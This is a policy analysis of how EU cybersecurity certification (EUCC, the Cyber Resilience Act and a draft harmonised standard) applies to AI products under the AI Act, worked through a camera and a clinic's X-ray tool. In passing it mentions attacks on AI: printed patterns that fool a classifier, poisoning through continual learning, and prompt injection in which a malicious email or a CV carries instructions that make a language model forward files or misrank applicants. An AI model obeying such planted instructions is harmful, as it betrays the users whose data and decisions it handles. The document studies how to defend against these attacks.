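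Finally, the maker chose the 5% limit itself. A competitor could write 40% into its security target, pass, and hold a certificate at the same assurance level. A protection profile for cameras would prevent this by setting one limit and one test method for all makers. This is the best argument for the profiles that ENISA's study proposed.

### What retraining does to the certificate

Six months later, the maker retrains the model on new pictures. The camera is no longer identical to the one the laboratory tested, so the maker has to ask the certification body how to treat the change before selling the retrained camera under the certificate.

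EUCC classifies changes as minor or major by whether they may weaken assurance, a distinction that does not fit this case well. The maker will say that retraining improved the camera, and it may be right on average. But training adjusts the whole model at once, and a version that recognises more people in the rain may be easier to fool with a pattern. Nobody can tell whether it is without repeating the tests. Eurosmart, a trade association for the digital security industry, criticised the draft definition of a major change for covering only negative effects. It wanted the definition to include any significant change that affects assurance, for better or worse. This would be the safer rule for trained models, because a vendor could not avoid a laboratory review just because it was confident in its new version.

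If the certification body treats the retraining as major, the laboratory can reuse its results for the network interface and the update mechanism, but it has to repeat the trials at the gate. Repeating them twice a year would be expensive. The maker could retrain less often, but the camera would be less accurate. It could also ask the laboratory to evaluate the retraining procedure in advance, including a fixed set of tests that each new model must pass. EUCC already allows something similar for patching, but that mechanism is designed for fixing vulnerabilities, not for routine retraining.

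Another possibility is fixed-time evaluation, in which the laboratory works within set limits on time and effort. The Commission suggests it for frequently updated software in its 2024 work programme, and there is already a European standard for it, EN 17640. It is cheaper because it is less thorough, so it would suit a low-risk camera better than one used for security at a power station.

A camera that keeps learning after installation would be much harder to certify. Each unit would learn from what it records at its own gate, so soon no two would be identical. An intruder could also influence the training by walking past in a chosen disguise every night. Bezombes and colleagues write that continuous learning in high-risk AI would require continuous checks on the data, continuous validation and, if needed, continuous certification. They considered these steps possible in concept, but in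 2023 researchers were still working out how to do them. For now, a vendor who wants an EUCC certificate would do best to switch learning off before delivery.

### Extend, start afresh, or agree on measurements first

The case for extending existing schemes is mainly practical. Most of the camera is ordinary hardware and software, and EUCC already has accredited laboratories, a legal basis and a procedure for withdrawing certificates. A new scheme would have to go through the same process, which took EUCC 55 months. According to Blot, ENISA also plans to set conditions for certifying software at the highest Common Criteria level, which could allow more AI products to be certified at level high.

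Extension works less well for AI that customers use through the cloud, which includes most large language models. Combining certificates would help only if the parts stayed secure when joined. The Commission's work programme warns of "uncontrollable or unpredictable side effects" from combining them carelessly. Even when a certified cloud platform runs a certified email program and a language model exactly as intended, a malicious email can instruct the model to forward the user's files.

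A separate scheme could cover a model from data collection to retraining under one set of rules. It could also make certificates valid for much less time than EUCC's five years and require laboratories to employ machine-learning specialists. The staffing requirement would address a gap, since Bezombes and colleagues found no standards that adequately described the skills needed to test and certify AI systems. However, EUCC could impose the same requirement on its laboratories.

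The main weakness of a separate scheme is that AI covers many types of product. A camera and a chatbot face different attackers and need different tests, and Bezombes and colleagues recommend analysing each system individually, with sector-specific standards where necessary. Many products would also fall under two schemes. The law may also limit what a scheme could cover. Blot lists organisations and "systems" among the things that schemes cannot yet certify under the Cybersecurity Act. An AI model sold as a product or service fits the Act, but a scheme that certified the model, its data supply and the company operating it as a single whole might not.

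The Commission has shown little interest in a separate scheme. It had not requested one by March 2023, and no later request appears to be public. Its 2024 work programme says only that the AI Act, among other new laws, may affect certification "in a longer term". The programme does not list AI among its areas for future schemes, which include digital identity wallets, managed security services and cryptography. In July 2026 ENISA opened a consultation on its draft scheme for managed security services (Digital Policy Alert, *European Union Agency for Cybersecurity opened consultation on draft cybersecurity certification scheme*, 2026).

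In its 2026 action plan, the Commission promises an EU capacity for evaluating AI models, due in 2027, which must cover cybersecurity. This body will examine what models can do and how well their providers limit the risks, but it "will not be a conformity assessment body". Its test methods could still help laboratories that certify products.

*On the role of ENISA in cybersecurity for AI* (Beltrán Pardo, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025), a paper from ENISA's Advisory Group of outside experts, proposes that ENISA publish minimum security baselines for different types of AI system, with common, quantifiable metrics and benchmarks. It suggests that standards bodies could supply the baselines, or that a private third party could oversee them, as Euro NCAP does for car safety. It also raises the idea of a regulator, like the EU's aviation safety agency, that could order changes to an AI system already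 on the market or restrict it until its maker had fixed a problem. These powers would deal with new attacks more directly than waiting for a certificate's next review.

The paper is weaker evidence in the certification debate than it appears. The Cybersecurity Act bars the Advisory Group from advising ENISA on certification, so the group replaced that topic with "technical guidance on evaluation processes". Because its members were not allowed to compare baselines with a certification scheme, the paper does not show that they preferred baselines.

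Their proposal is still the right place to start, because both other options depend on it. Certifying the hypothetical camera would require an agreed set of patterns, a number of trials and a limit, whether under EUCC or a new scheme. Pascu also lists evaluation standards as a prerequisite. Cybersecurity Act 2 would normally give ENISA 12 months for drafting, which is too little time to invent the tests as well.

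Existing standards provide some of the groundwork. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, published baseline security requirements for AI models and systems as TS 104 223 in April 2025 and later made them a European standard, EN 304 223. They cover the work of developers and operators from design to retirement, including testing, but set no maximum rate of successful attacks. ISO/IEC 27090 gives guidance on threats and countermeasures. According to iTeh Standards' *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment*, a European technical report sets out what an assessor may examine, including data, designs and organisations as well as finished systems. A laboratory could use all of these documents to plan an evaluation, but it would still have to decide for itself whether a 3% rate of successful attacks was acceptable.

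Waiting until researchers agree on how to measure every attack would postpone certification indefinitely. Image classifiers with a narrow task are a better starting point than general-purpose language models, because a protection profile can specify the distance, the lighting and the kinds of pattern, whereas a chatbot accepts almost any text. A trial profile for one type of camera would show whether two laboratories testing the same model get similar rates. ENISA has some experience with such trials. Blot says that pilots during the drafting of EUCC were very useful for checking whether new requirements could be applied, and for changing them where necessary.

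## Using a cybersecurity certificate to meet the AI Act

A company can use a cybersecurity certificate for its AI product to help meet one requirement of the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. The Act's main product rules apply to high-risk AI systems, and the provider is responsible for meeting them. The provider is the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name.

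### What Article 15 asks and what Article 42 grants

*Article 15*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and maintain it throughout their lifecycle. Under paragraph 5, which covers cybersecurity, a system must withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the provider must have measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control poisoning of training data or pre-trained components, adversarial inputs, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model.

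The paragraph sets no thresholds, so a provider can't tell whether a camera that misses 3% of disguised intruders is secure enough. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions. One difficulty is the boundary between cybersecurity and robustness, which in Article 15 concerns unintended errors and faults. If a shirt pattern hides its wearer from the camera, that is a security failure when an intruder chose the shirt for that purpose, but a robustness failure when a driver happened to be wearing it.

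Article 42(2) gives certified systems a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities must treat the system as meeting the requirement unless they can show otherwise. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 42*, on the Commission's guide to the law, gives the conditions:

- The high-risk AI system itself has a certificate, or a statement of conformity, under a scheme made under the Cybersecurity Act.
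- The Official Journal has published the reference of that scheme.
- The presumption extends only as far as the certificate covers the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15.

EUCC is the only one of the three schemes in use, and the Commission does not seem to have published a reference to it for this purpose. The Service Desk's page lists no scheme. A cautious provider would wait for a separate notice in the Official Journal, because that is what the same wording means when the AI Act uses it for harmonised standards. A vendor might argue that the Official Journal has already met the requirement by publishing the regulation that created EUCC.

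Even with a reference, a certificate's effect would depend largely on its security target. A certificate for the depot camera that covered only its network interface and updates would give no presumption of conformity for poisoned data or printed patterns. A regulator would have to compare the security target with Article 15 point by point. The certificate would also not show that the camera met the accuracy and robustness requirements, as a recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya makes clear.

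### Classification, dates and the assessment route

A provider first has to establish whether its system is high-risk. Annex I of the Act lists EU product laws, such as those on medical devices and lifts. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the law requires a third-party assessment of the product. Systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, including biometrics, critical infrastructure, recruitment and law enforcement, are also high-risk unless the provider documents that the system poses no significant risk. The depot camera would probably not be high-risk, because it detects people without identifying them. At a power station, it might count as a safety component of critical infrastructure.

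In July 2026, Parliament and Council postponed the duties through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) because standards and national authorities were late. The duties will now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to Annex I systems from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.

Systems on the market before the deadline are exempt from the duties until their design changes significantly. If a single unit was lawfully sold before the deadline, later units of the same type and model are exempt too. This gives vendors a reason to sell early and then leave the design alone, which is a poor incentive for security. Providers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

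The next step is to find the conformity assessment procedure under Article 43:

- For most Annex III uses, the provider follows internal control. It checks its own quality management, documentation and design, then signs a declaration. No outside body takes part.
- For biometrics, the provider may choose internal control only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications. Otherwise it needs a notified body, which is a conformity assessment body that a member state has designated for the task.
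- For Annex I products, the provider follows the procedure in the product law, and the assessment takes in the AI Act's requirements as well.

A cybersecurity certificate does not change which conformity assessment procedure applies to a high-risk AI system. Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid a notified body by applying harmonised standards. For a high-risk AI system, the manufacturer may use that option only if it has also applied standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's requirements for such systems, and a certificate cannot replace them. A face-recognition company that had not applied them would therefore still need a notified body, even if it had an EUCC certificate at level high.

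A cybersecurity certificate would leave most of the AI Act's requirements still to be met. The provider would still have to manage risks, govern its data, write technical documentation, keep logs, give users instructions, make human oversight possible and have a quality management system. For example, a recruitment tool could hold a cybersecurity certificate even if it had been trained on biased hiring decisions.

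### The standard from JTC 21

A harmonised standard is another way to gain the presumption. CEN and CENELEC, two of the European standards bodies, are writing one for AI cybersecurity in their joint committee JTC 21. The draft, *prEN 18282*, went out to the national standards bodies for comment on 7 May 2026, and DIN (2026), the German member, took comments until 15 July. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, in an undated list, describes it as still under development. Publication is planned for 12 January 2027.

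Under the draft, a provider describes the system and its setting, identifies vulnerabilities and threats, assesses the risks, chooses measures and tests them. Separate clauses cover each attack that Article 15 names, and another covers generative models. The testing rules cover what the attacker knows about the model and which events in its lifecycle should trigger new tests. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider may use another and justify it in the documentation.

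The clause on acceptance criteria is less than a page long, which suggests that it gives general principles rather than pass rates for particular products. Providers will probably still have to set many of their own limits.

The draft standard leaves out conventional security, such as the protection of servers and networks, so it would complement an EUCC certificate. A laboratory could evaluate the ordinary hardware and software, and the provider could apply the standard to the trained model.

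A standard will create a presumption of conformity only once the Commission has cited it in the Official Journal. The Commission first reviews whether the standard reflects the Act accurately, as its *General FAQ* explains. It cited EN 18286, on quality management, on 14 October 2026, only about three months after CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July, according to Digital Policy Alert. At that pace, the cybersecurity standard could be ready for use in spring 2027, months before the first high-risk duties apply.

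Faster development, however, means that the first edition of an AI standard may contain faults that reviewers have already pointed out. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional procedure under which an AI standard can skip its final vote if the national bodies have approved the draft. The committee then deals with their comments in the next version. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman, in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), called for more openness in how these standards are developed.

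### Through the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) sets security requirements for most hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. Its main duties apply from 11 December 2027, nine days after the first high-risk duties under the AI Act. Under Article 12 of the CRA, a high-risk AI system that the CRA covers also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act if the product and the manufacturer's procedures for handling vulnerabilities both meet the CRA's security requirements, and the EU declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 requires.

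The last condition means that a manufacturer cannot secure the camera's passwords and ignore its classifier, because under the CRA's recitals it should consider data poisoning and adversarial attacks when it assesses the risks. The same recitals, reproduced by Springlex (2024), limit the effect to requirements that the declaration covers. In July 2026 the legislature added a matching paragraph, Article 42(3), to the AI Act to make the link easier to find, without intending to change how the two laws interact.

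The AI Act normally determines who carries out the assessment, even for the CRA's requirements. Springlex's *Article 12 High-risk AI systems* describes the exception, which covers products that the CRA classes as important or critical. If the AI Act would let the provider assess such a product itself, the CRA's stricter procedure applies to the product's cybersecurity.

Under Article 27 of the CRA, the Commission can specify which EU certification schemes demonstrate conformity. Once it specifies a scheme, a certificate under that scheme at level "substantial" or above removes the manufacturer's duty to obtain a third-party assessment of the same requirements, according to Springlex. Every EUCC certificate would meet this minimum level.

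ENISA's *Cyber Resilience Act implementation via EUCC and its applicable technical elements* (2025) compares the CRA with EUCC and proposes technical additions that would let one evaluation cover the CRA's requirements. ENISA wants the results used in updated protection profiles and asks manufacturers and laboratories to try the approach in pilots. It calls the analysis "only exploratory" and notes that a presumption of conformity would need a formal legal act.

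The analysis suggests a two-step route for AI products. An EUCC certificate would help to show compliance with the CRA, and that compliance would satisfy the cybersecurity part of Article 15. The Commission would not need to cite EUCC under the AI Act. The route would still require evidence about attacks on the model, and a protection profile would be a sensible place to specify it.

Manufacturers can also use standards to comply with the CRA. The first came out on 18 November 2026, and more than 30 others are in preparation, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

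### The clinic's X-ray tool

The clinic in ENISA's feasibility study shows how these rules fit together. It sells other private clinics a tool that detects osteoporosis from X-rays and patients' age, gender and body mass.

ENISA concluded that the tool is probably a medical device that needs a third-party assessment. This makes it a high-risk AI system under Annex I, and the duties for such systems apply from August 2028. The clinic is now a manufacturer under medical-device law and a provider under the AI Act. The CRA excludes medical devices, so the clinic cannot use it to satisfy Article 15.

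A notified body for medical devices would assess the tool under both laws. The July 2026 amendments let such bodies check the AI Act's requirements if authorities have already verified their independence and technical competence. These bodies must also apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The Commission may reduce the overlap further, since by August 2027 it must specify where existing product laws protect people well enough to replace particular AI Act duties.

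In principle the platform falls outside the AI Act because it is a service for building AI systems, but its operator still has some obligations. Under Article 25(4), a company that supplies tools or services for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. The Act's recitals mention model training as one purpose of such services. Since the amendments, a breach can lead to a fine.

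If EUCS existed and the platform were certified under it, the certificate could show that the operator controlled access to the clinic's files, kept customers' data separate and handled incidents properly. Those measures would have made it harder for an outsider to alter the X-rays during training. The clinic could include the certificate in its technical documentation, and the notified body could reasonably give it some weight.

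But the certificate would not show that the X-rays were sound when the clinic uploaded them. If a technician had mislabelled 200 images, a secure platform would still have stored the wrong labels. The certificate also would not show whether the tool resists doctored images or reveals patients' data, or whether the buyers' computers are secure.

The platform's certificate would not create a presumption under Article 42(2) either, because that paragraph requires a certificate for the high-risk AI system, and the platform is a different product. To gain the presumption, the clinic would need to certify the tool itself or apply the JTC 21 standard once the Commission cites it.

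### When the tool changes

A year later, the clinic wants to retrain the tool on new X-rays. Under Article 43(4), a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the definition as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that affects compliance with the requirements, or a change to the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

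The clinic should therefore describe its retraining in advance. It could specify the type of images, the tests each new model must pass and the results that would stop a release. If it kept to this plan, retraining would not normally require a new assessment. Adding fracture detection would require one, because it gives the tool a new purpose. A similar rule can apply to a system that keeps learning after its sale, if the provider has set out the permitted changes beforehand.

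EUCC has no such rule for routine retraining. A provider that relied on a certificate could therefore have a lawful retrained version but no certificate to support its security claims until the certification body had dealt with the change. In the meantime, it would have to prove compliance with Article 15 another way.

A buyer can also take over the provider's duties. If one of the other clinics retrained the tool on its own patients' data and this amounted to a substantial modification, that clinic would become the provider of the modified version. The first clinic would generally have to give it technical documentation, disclose known failures and provide access for testing.

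### Why general-purpose models fall outside

A large language model that customers use for many tasks is a general-purpose AI model under the Act. The presumption of conformity in Article 42(2) does not apply to it, because that presumption concerns high-risk AI systems and the requirements of Article 15, and a model on its own is not a system.

Article 55 of the AI Act covers only general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The provider must ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. Theft is a major concern, since someone who copies the model's parameters can run it without the provider's safeguards. Article 15 deals more with attackers who change what a system does.

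Providers can rely on a code of practice to show that they meet Article 55, but a code does not create a presumption of conformity, as a harmonised standard could. A certificate for the data centre might serve as evidence, but it would have no special legal effect.

Article 15 applies again when somebody builds a high-risk system on the model. A company that uses a language model to rank job applicants must make the whole system secure, including against instructions hidden in a CV. It will need information from the model's developer. The amended Article 25(4) expressly mentions suppliers of AI models, which gives the company a legal basis to ask for test results, but a small firm may still have little bargaining power.

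### One certificate for several laws

A manufacturer of connected AI products may have to comply with the AI Act, the CRA and a product law, and its customers may have duties under the NIS2 Directive. All of these can require evidence about access control, updates or vulnerability handling. Industry argues for reusing certificates so that a laboratory tests these things only once, because repeated audits cost money and use up scarce specialists without making the product safer.

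In its Cybersecurity Act 2 proposal, the European Commission promotes certification as "a compliance tool for businesses" and expects less administrative work for bodies that assess products under several cybersecurity laws. The amended AI Act also requires the Commission to request standards that help companies comply with the Act and the product laws together.

One objection is that an EUCC evaluation examines whether a product resists attackers of a given strength, whereas the AI Act is also meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. A company might present a narrow certificate as general approval of its AI system. Article 42(2) guards against this by limiting the presumption of conformity to the requirements the certificate covers, but under internal control the provider is the first to check which requirements those are.

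Reusing a certificate also spreads mistakes. If a laboratory overlooks a weakness, regulators enforcing several laws may accept the same faulty result. Separate assessments give a second team a chance to find the weakness, although two teams using the same inadequate test would probably both miss it.

Cost makes certification less attractive to many AI providers. Most Annex III systems need no outside assessment under the AI Act, so an EUCC certificate would be an extra expense. Blancco's certification of a small file eraser took about fourteen months. A recruitment software company would find it hard to justify that much time and money for a presumption of conformity with part of Article 15. A manufacturer whose product already needs a third-party assessment under the CRA has far more to gain, because the certificate could replace that assessment and provide some of the evidence for Article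 15.
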